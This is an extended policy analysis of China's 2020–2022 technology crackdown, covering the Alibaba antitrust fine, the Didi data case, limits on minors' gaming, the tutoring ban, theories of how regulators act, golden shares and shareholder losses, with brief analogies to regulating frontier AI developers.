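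SAMR published a long decision setting out its evidence and reasoning. By Pekingnology's count, SAMR used sixteen paragraphs to explain why sales by companies and sales by individuals belong to the same market, which Alibaba had disputed. Alibaba had also argued that merchants signed the exclusivity agreements voluntarily and got extra promotion in return, and that it needed exclusivity to protect its investment in them. SAMR replied that some merchants had received nothing in return, and that Alibaba would not have had to punish willing partners. It added that Alibaba's spending on shoppers and promotions served the whole site, so the company could recover that money without binding any particular merchant to exclusivity.

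An outsider could check this reasoning and object to it. SAMR concluded that rivals put little competitive pressure on Alibaba. Pekingnology pointed out that, according to the same decision, Alibaba's share of platform revenue had fallen from 86% in 2015 to 71% in 2019, and the market as a whole had become less concentrated. The decline weakens SAMR's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because 71% is still a very large share.

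The CAC published a short announcement and a set of answers from an unnamed official. Webster (2022) translated both in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*. The official described sixteen violations, including collecting screenshots from users' photo albums, taking facial recognition data from passengers and storing drivers' identity numbers without encryption. The official said Didi had illegally handled 64.7 billion pieces of personal information. About 54 billion of these, or 83%, came from analysing where passengers intended to travel without clearly telling them.

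Much of the case remained secret. The CAC said that Didi's handling of data had seriously affected national security, but withheld the details on national security grounds. It also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and evading supervision, without saying which instructions the company had disobeyed. The CAC official who discussed the case did not mention the New York listing. Pekingnology's *Cyberspace regulator's Q&A on DiDi's $1.2b fine* observed that the CAC had not published a calculation of the fine either.

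Critics also objected that the CAC was applying the Personal Information Protection Law retroactively. The CAC relied partly on this law, which took effect in November 2021, but dated Didi's violations from June 2015. It replied that the violations had continued into 2022, when the law was in force. Even so, the law had been in force for less than nine months of the seven years over which the CAC said the violations took place, and it best explains the size of the fine.

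Other companies could work out from SAMR's decision which contracts and penalties they had to drop. They could learn which data practices to avoid from the CAC's announcement, but not how to list shares abroad safely or how seriously to take an official's advice. The two documents differed partly because the CAC, as a joint Party and state body, faces fewer demands for openness than SAMR.

### Why losing new users hurt more than a fine

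Didi lost $38 billion in market value in a month, about 32 times its eventual fine. The ban on new users was one cause. Investors also feared that Didi would have to leave New York, and they were selling shares in other Chinese internet companies at the time. But Alibaba's shares rose after it was fined nearly as large a percentage of its yearly sales, which suggests that the size of Didi's fine was not what frightened its investors.

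A ban on new users does more damage the longer it lasts. Suppose 10% of Didi's 377 million users normally stop using the app each year and are replaced by new ones. With no new users for eighteen months, the number falls to about 322 million, a loss of 55 million. Rivals can sign up the people who would have joined Didi. Drivers then have fewer passengers and more reason to work for another app, so the remaining passengers wait longer. The ban's actual effect on Didi is hard to separate from that of China's Covid restrictions, which also kept people from travelling in 2022.

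A fine has a legal maximum, and a company can treat it as a cost of doing business. If exclusive dealing had added 5 billion yuan a year to Alibaba's profits from 2015 to 2019, the company would have gained 25 billion yuan and paid 18.2 billion, keeping 6.8 billion even though SAMR caught it. The order to stop, the three years of reports and the chance of a heavier penalty next time gave Alibaba more reason to change than the fine did.

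Didi could not end the ban by paying a fine, because only the CAC could decide when to lift it. The CAC could therefore keep demanding more, including changes that no law required. This makes control over market access a stronger tool of restraint than a fine, but also easier to abuse, because a company losing customers every month cannot spend years contesting a ban in court.

The app store ban did not prevent Didi's listing. Didi went ahead either because it did not expect such a severe response or because it thought the money was worth the risk. A threat only deters a company that believes it, and before July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China had never punished a company in this way for ignoring its advice on a listing.

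Chatbots also reach many of their users through app stores, so the CAC could cut an AI company off from new customers as it did Didi. Removal would seriously threaten a company that depends on subscriptions. It would do much less to stop a laboratory from training its next model, which requires no users as long as investors or a parent company keep paying for the chips.

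## Limits on children's gaming and the ban on for-profit tutoring

SAMR and the CAC each wanted to change how a company behaved. The NPPA had a harder task with online gaming, because it gave orders to companies but wanted to change children's habits. The ban on for-profit tutoring, also introduced in the summer of 2021, raises a similar problem because it applied to companies but was meant to change what parents did.

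### The permitted hours

The National Press and Publication Administration (NPPA) issued its first notice on playing time on 25 October 2019. According to the legal scholar Leon Xiao's summary in *People's Republic of China Legal Update*, game companies had to shut out everyone under 18 between 10 pm and 8 am and limit them to 1.5 hours a day, or 3 hours on public holidays. Companies could take no money from children under 8, at most 200 yuan a month from those aged 8 to 15, and at most 400 yuan a month from those aged 16 and 17. The notice placed duties only on the companies, so a child who got round the limits did not break its rules.

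A much stricter notice followed on 30 August 2021. From 1 September, companies could let minors play only from 8 pm to 9 pm on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and official holidays, according to Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021).

| | 2019 notice | 2021 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 1.5 hours, between 8 am and 10 pm | No play |
| Friday | 1.5 hours, between 8 am and 10 pm | 8 pm to 9 pm |
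| Saturday and Sunday | 1.5 hours (3 hours on Xiao's reading) | 8 pm to 9 pm |
| Official holidays | 3 hours, between 8 am and 10 pm | 8 pm to 9 pm |
| Trial play without an identity check | Up to 1 hour every 15 days on each device | None |

In a sequel under the same title, Xiao (2021) calculated that the limit for a normal week fell from 13.5 hours to 3, a cut of 77.8%. He counted Saturdays and Sundays as holidays (5 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 = 13.5). But the Chinese text of the earlier rule allowed three hours only on "statutory holidays", which the 2021 notice lists separately from weekends. If weekends were ordinary days, the old limit was 10.5 hours (7 × 1.5) and the cut was about 71%.

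The National Press and Publication Administration (NPPA) said many parents had found the 2019 limits on children's online gaming too loose (Li, 2021, *Stricter limits on minors' online gaming*). It said it had kept one hour of play because some teachers and parents accepted moderate gaming. The NPPA's 2021 notice did not cover offline games.

### How a game checks a player's age

Companies enforce these hours through a state identity system. The Party's Propaganda Department is closely involved, and its service centre issued the system's user manual in February 2021. The technical specification from the same month shows how a game and the system exchange information:

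1. The player enters a name and an 18-digit national identity number.
2. The game company encrypts these and sends them to the state system with its own code for the account.
3. The system checks the name against the number. It should normally respond in about 0.3 seconds, but if it can't give a result at once, the company can ask again for up to 48 hours.
4. If the details match, the system returns a 38-character code for the player. The first six characters encode the player's date of birth.
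5. The company works out the player's age and locks minors out when the permitted time ends.
6. The company reports each log-on and log-off to the system within three minutes.

According to the official answers to companies' questions, both the company running a game and the channels distributing it must connect to the state's real-name verification system, and a game that isn't connected must stop operating. The state therefore has a record of when each registered person plays, and can use it to check companies' compliance without visiting their offices.

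But the system only checks that a name matches an identity number, so it can't detect who is holding the phone. A child can use a parent's identity number, pick up a phone on which an adult is already logged in, or buy an account an adult registered. The NPPA acknowledged in 2021 that some minors were using their parents' details or buying adult identities.

A company can close part of this gap by scanning the player's face at log-on and during play. Tencent had already announced a stricter check in 2018, when it said it would compare new players' details with police data for its most popular game, Honour of Kings, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent launches strictest verification system yet to detect minors*. Xiao points out that the 2021 notice did not require face scans, so each company could decide whether to use them.

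### Buying an adult's account for less than 20 yuan

Between 9 and 15 May 2022, eight months after the limits took effect, the Chinese research institute 南财合规科技研究院, part of the Southern Finance media group, tested how well they worked in 20 popular mobile games. Its staff borrowed the real identities of a 5-year-old and a 16-year-old. *20款手游未成年人保护机制测评（2022）* (2022) reports that 18 games kept to the permitted hours and the spending limits, and that the other two refused to register anyone under 18.

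The testers then posed as children looking for a way round the system. On a leading shopping site, they found adult accounts for 17 of the 20 games. Most cost less than 20 yuan (about $3) to buy, or 2 to 10 yuan an hour to rent. Many listings required buyers to be 18, but nobody checked the testers' ages. One account gave them access to three games run by NetEase, another large game company.

The three exceptions all belonged to Tencent, which used face scans. In September 2021 the institute's reporters found a rental service that offered to get customers past the scan for Honour of Kings. By May 2022 a seller refused to help and insisted minors could not use the service. Tencent had sued companies that helped minors get round the limits and had acted against rental services. Its results suggest a company can make evasion harder if it has enough money and a reason to try.

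The test shows that evasion was easy but does not measure how many children did it. Not every company obeyed even the basic rule. According to their enforcement report, inspectors in Xiamen opened a local company's gaming app on the night of 18 April 2023 and found that minors' accounts could still play and pay in three games after 10 pm. The NPPA said it had inspected tens of thousands of games in 2020 and dealt with more than 50 companies. Checking that many games takes far more work than monitoring a single large company such as Tencent.

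### A study of seven billion hours of play

The largest independent study of the limits found no fall in heavy gaming after the 2019 rules. Zendle, Flick and colleagues, including Xiao, published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 as "No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming". Their data came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and record playing time.

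The data covered 7.04 billion hours of play in mainland China from 16 August 2019 to 16 January 2020, about 11 weeks on either side of 1 November, when the rules took effect. The roughly 2.4 billion player profiles outnumbered China's population because each player had a separate profile for each game. The researchers counted a week of play as heavy if a profile was active for at least four hours a day on at least six days. This measure misses a child who spends two hours a day on each of two games.

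Before the rules, 0.77% of profiles played heavily in an average week. Afterwards 0.88% did. The researchers compared the odds of heavy play, meaning the share of heavy players divided by the share of everyone else:

(0.0088 ÷ 0.9912) ÷ (0.0077 ÷ 0.9923) ≈ 1.14.

The odds of heavy play rose by about 14%. With so much data, even a trivial change is statistically significant, so the researchers had decided in advance to treat only a doubling or halving of the odds as important. They did not conclude that the rules had backfired. Heavy play rose by more in Russia, Poland, Belgium and several other countries over the same weeks.

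They also followed 10,000 profiles that had played in every one of the 22 weeks. The odds of heavy play in this group were 25% higher under the rules, after adjusting for players' usual loss of interest in a game over time. This sample included people who seemed to be in China before November and abroad afterwards, as they would if they had started using a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location.

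The study was not designed to test the 2021 rule, but at reviewers' request the researchers added a simpler, unplanned comparison of the 11 weeks before and after 1 September 2021. Heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59% of profiles, and average play from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week. The earlier weeks included most of the school summer holiday, so one might have expected play to fall afterwards even without a new rule. The comparison cannot separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that changed that autumn.

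The most serious limitation is that Unity did not record players' ages. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If the share was similar in Unity's data, a small increase in adults' play could hide even a large drop in children's. Average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week after the 2019 rules. To produce that rise, adults would have had to play about 8% more if children's playing time was unchanged, or about 11% more if it had halved. The study's data are consistent with both cases.

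The timing also weakens the test of the 2019 rules. Companies had until the end of that year to verify the identities of their existing players, and this grace period covered almost nine of the 11 weeks the researchers counted as "after". Many children could have been playing during that time without the company knowing their age. The 2021 comparison is better in this respect because the state identity system was in place by then.

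Most of Unity's data came from games by small companies, which may be less able to check ages than Tencent. Zendle and colleagues suggest that heavy players may have moved to these games from those of large companies, but they still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation for their results. That conclusion is too strong for children as a group, because the study does not show whether children played less. It is good evidence that the rules did not greatly reduce heavy play across a large part of the market.

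South Korea's experience gives some support to the sceptics. From 2011 the country barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 am. Xiao cites research finding that teenagers neither used the internet less nor slept longer. Less than a week before the NPPA tightened its own rules, the South Korean government announced that it would abolish the law.

### What the industry's figures count

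China's gaming industry gave a more favourable account. The games committee of its main trade association reported that China had fewer players in the second half of 2021 than in the first, and 南财合规科技研究院 attributes the decline mainly to the new limits. The association had an interest in showing that the limits worked, because it was also in charge of the industry's pledge to enforce them, which 411 companies had signed by the end of the year.

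A company's figures on minors include only the minors it can identify, so they can greatly exaggerate the effect of a limit on play. Suppose 1,000 children each play for 10 hours a week on their own accounts. After the rule takes effect, they all keep to three hours on those accounts, but 400 of them play for another seven hours on a parent's account. In the company's records, children's weekly play falls from 10,000 hours to 3,000, or by 70%. The true total falls to 5,800 hours, or by 42%.

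Surveys of children or parents could pick up the missing hours, though people may not admit to evading a rule that the government strongly supports. A better study would ask families for access to all the accounts a child uses and compare the child's playing time before and after a rule change.

Companies had little to lose by obeying. Players under 16 accounted for only 2.6% of Tencent's game receipts in China in the second quarter of 2021, and those under 12 for 0.3%. Xiao thought that some companies would do better to exclude minors than to pay for the checks, which may be why two of the games in the 2022 test did not let them register. Companies also earn money from evasion, since a child using an adult's account has no monthly spending limit. Tencent still tried to prevent it, probably because the harm regulators could do to the company outweighed what it could earn from children.

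### The freeze on new games

The NPPA could harm the companies more by withholding approval for new games. Every game needs a licence before it can legally be sold in China, and the NPPA has repeatedly stopped issuing them. By Reuters' count, the freeze that ended in April 2022 had lasted nine months, so it began in July 2021, before the NPPA announced the stricter limits on children's playing hours.

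The freeze kept new games for adults as well as children out of the app stores. It did not depend on identity checks, so a child could not get round it by borrowing a parent's phone. As with Ant's listing, officials did not have to prove an offence. The main way round the freeze was to play on foreign servers, which the Chinese rules did not reach.

The freeze on new game licences did little to stop people playing, because games that already had a licence stayed on sale. The industry's revenue in China still rose by 6.4% in 2021, to 296.5 billion yuan. The companies most at risk were those waiting to release their first game. A nine-month freeze can close a studio that has a finished game but only enough cash for six months of wages, while Tencent can keep earning money from Honour of Kings. Freezing licences can therefore strengthen an industry's largest companies.

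### Tutoring companies and private tutors

The tutoring rules of July 2021 went further than any of the limits on gaming. They were part of a Party and government policy to reduce the burden of homework and outside classes on children in the nine years of compulsory schooling. Companies could no longer teach school subjects for profit. An analyst in a forum by DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, described the industry as "obliterated" and said companies had to give up their main business and register as non-profits.

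The ban on for-profit tutoring was disastrous for investors because a non-profit can charge parents for lessons but can't pay any surplus to shareholders. Alibaba kept its shopping sites after its fine, and Didi kept its existing passengers while it was barred from signing up new ones, but listed tutoring companies lost the right to profit from the lessons that had attracted their shareholders.

Another contributor to the forum, a lecturer at Leiden University, treated tutoring as an exception for this reason. In his view, the government wanted to correct the platform companies, which it considered essential to China's development, but showed no such concern for online education. The tutoring ban is therefore strong evidence that the state can close an industry it does not value, but weaker evidence that leaders would do the same to one they consider strategically important, such as AI.

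The rules were easy to enforce against large companies. A tutoring chain needs classrooms, advertisements, a payment system and usually an app, all of which officials can find. A teacher who gives lessons at a kitchen table for cash is much harder to find. If a company with one million pupils closed and its pupils carried on in private groups of five, officials would have to find 200,000 groups instead of giving an order to one company.

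Parents had good reason to look for such tutors, because the rules did not create more places at good schools and universities, and a child who gave up lessons could still fall behind one who kept them. Even parents who wanted all tutoring to stop might pay for it as long as others did. Private groups are also likely to cost more per child than large online classes, in which case the ban would fall hardest on poorer families. The company closures do not show how far tutoring declined overall, and secret lessons are hard to count.

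In both cases the state could readily control a small number of visible companies but had much less control over what families did at home. Frontier AI developers are closer to the tutoring chains, because training a model takes so many chips that few companies can do it. The use of AI is much more dispersed. Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, people can run copies on their own machines. An order to the laboratory could stop its next model but would not remove those copies.

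## How an order passes from the leadership to regulators and firms

Regulators already had the powers they needed for most of the crackdown. The law already barred exclusive dealing when JD.com complained about Alibaba in 2015, and the PBOC had been drafting stricter rules for companies like Ant since 2018. Yet the financial regulators, SAMR, the CAC and the NPPA all moved against large companies in the ten months from November 2020 to August 2021. Angela Zhang attributes this to what officials stood to gain or lose by acting. Another explanation starts with how China reorganised its agencies in 2018.

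### Zhang's dynamic pyramid

Zhang (2024), in *High wire*, calls her theory the dynamic pyramid model. Its three parts are hierarchy, which describes the structure of Chinese regulation, volatility, which describes its process, and fragility, which describes its likely results. The top Party leaders are at the peak of the pyramid, followed by the regulators, the companies, and finally the people who use the platforms or work through them. Yan (2025), in a review of the book also titled *High Wire*, explains that the image comes from a circus act in which acrobats form a human pyramid on a tightrope.

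Hierarchy matters because orders move down it easily but information moves up it slowly. The leaders can't master every subject, so they leave most decisions to the regulators. Regulators depend on their superiors for promotion and rarely have to defend their decisions in court, so they care mainly about what the leaders want. Zhang told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that officials in this position do either very little or too much.

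Suppose an official suspected in 2016 that an online retailer was abusing its power. The leaders had endorsed the platforms as a new source of growth. If the official opened a case and investment fell, he or she would be the obvious person to blame. The harm from doing nothing might take years to appear, and other agencies would share the blame for it. President Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which began in 2012, made officials even more afraid of mistakes. Yan calls the result "lazy governance".

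A problem could grow very large in the meantime. According to Zhang, the number of websites for lending between individuals rose from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015. Existing financial rules did not cover these sites, and it was unclear which agency was responsible for them. The banking regulator did not introduce a full set of rules until 2016. When the industry collapsed, investors lost about 800 billion yuan, according to Rogier Creemers, a lecturer at Leiden University who contributed to the DigiChina forum.

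The companies also worked to keep regulators passive. They hired former officials, paid for academics' projects and conferences, and let politically connected investors buy early stakes. Zhang describes how they weakened the E-Commerce Law of 2018, whose early drafts emphasized regulation more than growth. Alibaba and Tencent got their own reports to Xi and Premier Li, who agreed that the law should help the industry develop, and the final version dropped or diluted many of the platforms' duties. Some of the leaders' information about the platforms therefore came from the platforms themselves.

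A signal from the leadership reverses an official's incentives. Holding back now looks disloyal, while going too far carries little risk. Agencies also compete for authority, and each can use the signal to claim more. Marco Colino's *The Incursion of Antitrust into China's Platform Economy* recounts that in December 2020 the Party announced it would strengthen antitrust enforcement to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". The same month, SAMR announced its investigation of Alibaba in one sentence on its website.

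Alibaba's shares then fell by more than 13%, a loss of over $100 billion, or at least 35 times the fine SAMR imposed four months later. Zhang told Hendrix that she thought SAMR had done this damage deliberately, because it had never made such a surprise announcement before. Intent is hard to prove, but the fall shows how an agency can punish a company merely by letting investors know that the leaders' attitude has changed.

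Scholars call this pattern campaign-style enforcement, a short, intense burst of activity after a political signal, with much weaker enforcement before and after. This is what Zhang means by volatility. In a 2021 draft, Zhang compared it to "bang-bang control", an engineering term for a controller with only two settings. A heater that is either off or at full power will keep a room comfortable if its thermometer is accurate, but if the readings arrive an hour late, the room gets too cold before the heater comes on and too hot before it goes off. Zhang sees the same delay in China's handling of Covid-19, when local officials in Wuhan suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks before the central leadership imposed a drastic lockdown.

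Fragility refers to the results. Hasty penalties have side effects, such as frightened investors, and the leaders learn of these late as well. They then relax the rules, and the old problems can build up again. Zhang said in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that the crackdown seemed to have entrenched the dominant companies instead of bringing in new ones. Yeo's review of her book, *HIGH WIRE*, describes a feedback loop in which erratic enforcement erodes confidence in the market, and the party-state uses that loss to justify intervening again.

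### The reorganisation of 2018

The other explanation is that, before 2018, several agencies shared responsibility for most areas of internet regulation and made policy by bargaining with each other. They fought over attractive subjects and passed awkward ones to each other. A company could exploit the gaps, as Ant did when it presented itself to financial regulators as a technology company.

In March 2018 the Party's Central Committee began a reorganization that affected more than 80 central Party and state bodies. It concentrated power within separate fields rather than creating a single regulator for the internet. Political scientists call this arrangement domain-specific centralization. They measure how centralized a field is by how many agencies can block a decision, how freely the lead agency can decide, and how closely it is tied to the Party.

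| Field | Agencies able to block a decision | Freedom of the lead agency | Tie to the Party | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 3, down from 4 | Greater than before, but other regulators still limit the PBOC | Looser: regulators belong to the government | Low |
| Antitrust | 1, down from 3 | Medium: the antitrust bureau is part of SAMR | Looser: SAMR belongs to the government | Medium |
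| Data security | 1, down from several | High | Close: the CAC is a joint Party and state body | High |

In finance, the government merged the banking and insurance regulators into the CBIRC and gave the PBOC the job of drafting the main laws for both industries. The securities regulator, the CSRC, stayed separate. SAMR replaced the earlier antitrust agencies, one of which had only about a dozen people working on antitrust cases. The CAC gained the most. It became the office of a permanent Party commission chaired by Xi and borrowed fewer staff and resources from other ministries.

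The theory predicts a different style of enforcement for each level of centralization. Divided authority in finance would lead to unresolved conflict and sudden intervention. A single agency with limited freedom, such as SAMR, would follow rules. The CAC would act fast, but with few checks on its judgement.

### Ant, Alibaba and Didi under both theories

The centralization theory explains the conflict over Ant between the CSRC and the PBOC well. Neither could overrule the other, and the deadlock lasted until Vice-Premier Liu He's committee stepped in. Zhang adds a reason for the timing, arguing that once Jack Ma had publicly attacked the regulators, they could no longer keep the problem from the leaders.

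But the PBOC does not fit her description of officials who wait for a signal, since it had issued new rules for companies like Ant in September 2020, before Ma spoke. She also argues that leaders intervene when public anger threatens to become a crisis. Such anger had arisen before, for example when drivers murdered passengers who were using a Didi car-sharing service, but the crackdown started with a speech and a share sale rather than an outcry among the platforms' users.

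In Alibaba's case, Zhang's theory explains the long delay. The authorities had answered complaints about exclusive dealing with weaker laws, whose fines were so low that companies paid them and continued the practice. After the signal of December 2020, SAMR finished its case in 107 days. Zhang also predicts overreach, but SAMR set a fine closer to the legal minimum than to the maximum. In February 2021, with the campaign well under way, it dropped from its draft antitrust guidelines several clauses that would have made platforms easier to prosecute. Zhang herself describes this as a lobbying success for the companies.

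The centralization theory does better here, because SAMR had sole charge of the law and drew much of its leadership from an agency used to following written procedures. But the theory does not explain why SAMR waited more than two years to use its new position. The government raised the rank of SAMR's antitrust bureau in November 2021 and enlarged its staff by 25% in 2022, both too late to help with the Alibaba case. Yeo notes that rivalries inside SAMR continued to divide its authority after 2018. Counting it as one agency may therefore overstate how united it was.

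The CAC handled Didi with the speed and secrecy that the centralization theory predicts. It later extended its own authority over foreign listings without following the joint procedure that cybersecurity law required. But it was fast only at the start, taking 384 days from opening the review to fining Didi, more than three times as long as SAMR took with Alibaba. Zhang's theory does not easily explain why, in the weeks before the listing, the CAC only advised Didi to wait. The campaign was then at its height, and an official eager to please the leaders might have been expected to do more. The simplest explanation is that the CAC had no formal power to stop the listing.

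The centralization theory attributes the sudden action against Ant to divided authority and the sudden action against Didi to concentrated authority. Because it explains the same behaviour by opposite causes, it is hard to prove wrong. It also rests on one company in each field. Alibaba cooperated with SAMR, while Didi had ignored the CAC's advice, so the companies' own conduct may explain why the regulators behaved differently.

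The treatment of delivery riders and drivers provides better evidence. The leaders signalled that platforms should treat these workers better, but responsibility for platform labour stayed divided among agencies, and little serious enforcement followed. A signal is evidently not enough if no agency has the authority to act on it. The most plausible account therefore uses both theories. The 2018 reorganisation gave certain agencies the means to act, and the signal in late 2020 gave them all a reason to act at the same time. Neither theory predicts when the leaders will send such a signal. Yeo identifies this as an open question for generative AI, which officials have so far encouraged much as they once encouraged platforms.

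### What the leaders wanted

Observers have proposed four main motives for the crackdown, and the evidence for each comes from different cases.

The PBOC's long-standing worry about the financial risk of online lending best explains the action against Ant. Zhang told Hendrix that regulators also feared a bubble, because investors valued Ant at about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan Chase. These concerns have little to do with Alibaba's treatment of merchants or with children's gaming.

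A desire for Party control could explain all the cases, but that breadth is also a weakness of the explanation. Its supporters point out that the crackdown came in the two years before the 2022 Party Congress, when the leaders had reason to show that no businessman was beyond their reach. The CAC's complaint that Didi had only pretended to obey fits this view. In the DigiChina forum, Creemers accepted that control was part of the explanation but called it incomplete. He asked why Tencent and Didi suffered if the aim was to humble Ma, and what the Party wanted to use its control for.

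"Common prosperity" is the Party's slogan for reducing inequality. Officials pressed platforms to charge small merchants less and to treat drivers and couriers better, which Zhang reads as an effort to win public support. But labour was the field where enforcement stayed weak, and one would expect it to have been strictest there if equality had been the main aim.

Rivalry with the United States could explain the action against Didi, since officials did not want foreigners to obtain the company's data. It does not explain the action against Ant well, because the same rivalry was one reason the CSRC wanted Ant's share sale to go ahead. Some observers also believe that the leaders meant to push money out of shopping and games and into semiconductors and other strategic technologies. Money did move in that direction, but the leaders may have welcomed the shift without having planned it.

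Several contributors to the DigiChina forum objected to the search for a single motive because they doubted that there had been a single crackdown. Creemers pointed out that robotics, semiconductors and biotechnology went almost untouched, and that venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. Johanna Costigan of the Asia Society argued that the action against tutoring and video games reflected the Party's ideology and had little to do with regulating technology. Tom Nunlist of the research firm Trivium China called the crackdown a collection of separate overhauls. He noted that officials grouped these under the phrase "disorderly expansion of capital", which appeared only after the campaign had begun.

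The record supports much of this objection. Work on the data security and personal information laws started in 2018, and in 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for platforms that contained many of the later measures. But the leaders' change of attitude, not the measures' separate origins, explains why so many agencies acted within the same ten months. Agencies had been preparing their own projects for years and carried them out when the political risk disappeared. This makes the crackdown less impressive as a feat of central planning. It also suggests that agencies respond fastest to a signal from the leadership when they already have a law drafted or a case prepared.

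### Party branches and special state shares

In the main cases, orders reached companies from outside, through summonses, published notices and instructions to app stores. The party-state also has permanent channels inside companies.

Some of these channels are older than the CAC. Yan, who studied Chinese internet companies more than a decade ago, recalls that propaganda officials sent daily censorship instructions to employees' mobile phones. The companies typically kept a room for the police in their offices. Officers came mainly before festivals or at politically sensitive times, and they could take control of an office by unplugging its internet connection.

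Party branches, or committees in larger companies, organise the Party members among a company's staff. They can pass the leaders' priorities to the company and report back on its managers. Yan goes much further, claiming that companies must now have a branch and that it directly controls their major operations and decisions, but offers no evidence for this. The Didi case suggests that such control was at least incomplete in 2021, since a branch that made the company's major decisions would hardly have let it list in New York against the CAC's advice. Branches may have grown stronger since then, but the existence of a branch does not show how much power it has.

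The state has also bought small stakes with special rights, known as golden shares. A state fund that owned 1% of a company through ordinary shares would lose any vote in which the other owners disagreed with it. A right to appoint a director would let the fund hear about a planned listing or product months in advance, and a right to approve certain decisions would let it block them.

In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics research institute in Washington, said that golden shares could bring board seats and control over content strategy. He added that in 2015 the idea had served the opposite purpose, as a way for the state to sell its majority holdings in strategic companies without losing all influence. According to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, the CAC controls a fund that holds golden shares, acquired under government pressure, in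 the social media companies ByteDance and Weibo. The method has since spread to AI. Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State* (2026) mentions that a national fund holds a small voting stake in the AI developer DeepSeek.

Much less is known about how officials use these rights. Lauren Dudley of the research firm Rhodium Group warned in the same forum that golden shares might force companies to put government priorities ahead of profit, but neither she nor Chorzempa named a decision that a state-appointed director had changed. This kind of private influence leaves few traces, because a company that expects a director to object may drop a plan before anyone votes on it.

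Golden shares also differ from the larger stakes that state companies took in Ant's businesses. Chorzempa reported that Ant had to sell half of its lending business to state companies and would keep only 35% of its credit-scoring business. Those sales raised capital and diluted Ant's ownership, whereas a golden share gives the state influence while leaving almost all the ownership in private hands.

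### Strong commands and weak supervision

A regulator with a clear signal and a visible target can restrain a company within days. Steady supervision is harder, because officials must look for problems the leaders have not asked about and report bad news about companies the leaders may favour. It also takes more people. Zhang's book describes the CAC as short of staff and resources compared with older ministries, which Yeo finds hard to reconcile with its political power. Both can be true, because a few officials can order the app stores to remove Didi, but checking how thousands of companies handle data every year takes a large, experienced staff.

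Regulators promised in 2023 to replace the campaign with "normalized supervision", meaning regular oversight with fewer shocks. Karman Lucero of Yale Law School argued in the DigiChina forum that the new laws had permanently changed companies' position. According to DigiChina's *Is China's tech 'crackdown' over?*, the contributors shared only the expectation that the state would keep watching the digital economy more closely. Permanent laws give officials rules to enforce between campaigns, but officials still have an incentive to overlook violations when the leaders want growth.

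Zhang has since become more optimistic about how the leaders learn what is happening in the economy. In the Sinica Podcast episode, she and the management scholar Alex Yang compare the Chinese state to a company such as Apple, which sets rules for an ecosystem and lets other firms compete within it. In their view, the state therefore needs much less information than it would under central planning. Competition reveals which products sell and which firms can make them cheaply, but it is much less likely to reveal a danger that every competitor would prefer to hide.

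This system would therefore be well suited to enforcing an order to stop one large training run, provided that the leaders' wishes were clear and one agency had the authority to carry them out. A lasting limit on the speed of AI development would depend on officials continuing to check the laboratories after the leaders had turned to other matters.

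## What the crackdown cost and what it changed in the industry

Shareholders lost far more than regulators collected in fines. By several accounts, China's large internet companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, though these accounts cover different companies and different months.

After SAMR published draft antitrust rules on 10 November 2020, internet companies lost $260 billion in two days (Fortune, 2020), an early loss that is easy to tie to regulation. Later counts cover much longer periods. Free Malaysia Today's *China's crackdown wipes hundreds of billions off top companies' values* (2021) gave Alibaba's loss since Jack Ma's speech, Yu's *Tencent, Alibaba have erased $1trn in value over last year* counted from the market's record high in February 2021, and Inquirer's *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech* (2023) started with the suspension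 of Ant's share sale.

| Period | Companies | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 November 2020 | Internet companies including Tencent, Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan | $260 billion | Fortune |
| Late October 2020 to September 2021 | Alibaba | More than $400 billion | Free Malaysia Today |
| February 2021 to March 2022 | Tencent and Alibaba | More than $1 trillion | Yu |
| February 2021 to March 2022 | All members of the Hang Seng Tech Index | $2.1 trillion | Yu |
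| November 2020 to July 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com | About $1.1 trillion | Inquirer |

The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, reached its record three months after regulators stopped Ant's share sale, so investors evidently did not yet expect a long campaign. Losses measured from that peak also include any fall that would have happened in an overheated market without new rules.

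A company's market value can fall without an equal loss to the economy. If Alibaba charged its merchants 10 billion yuan a year less, its shares would fall because investors would expect lower profits, but the merchants would keep the 10 billion.

### Other reasons for the losses

Regulation was only one reason share prices fell. Fortune (2022) reported that China's Covid lockdowns had reduced shopping and disrupted Alibaba's deliveries, and that Tencent partly blamed the slowdown for a double-digit fall in quarterly advertising sales. A property slump that began in 2021 made households more cautious about spending. Investors also feared that the United States would force Chinese companies off its exchanges. Crippa, Kalyanpur and Newman (2025) found that the Trump administration's actions against Tencent lowered the value of Tencent and other Chinese companies.

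Higher interest rates reduce what investors will pay today for profits they expect years from now. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $82 today at an annual rate of 2%, but only $56 at 6%. But the US central bank did not start raising its rate until March 2022, and the Hang Seng Tech Index had already fallen 65% by then. Interest rates therefore explain more of the losses after that month than before it.

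The companies also cut jobs. Alibaba and Tencent said in 2022 that they were shrinking their workforces, but Covid and the weak economy also gave them reasons to cut. Job losses from the tutoring ban are easier to attribute to the crackdown because the ban ended a line of business outright. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people in 2021, according to its founder.

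### Alibaba's shares and profit margins

Researchers use event studies to estimate the effect of one announcement on share prices, separate from everything else that moves them. They predict a company's return from the market's return and call the difference between the actual and predicted returns the abnormal return. If the market falls 2% and a company that normally moves with it falls 10%, the abnormal return is −8%.

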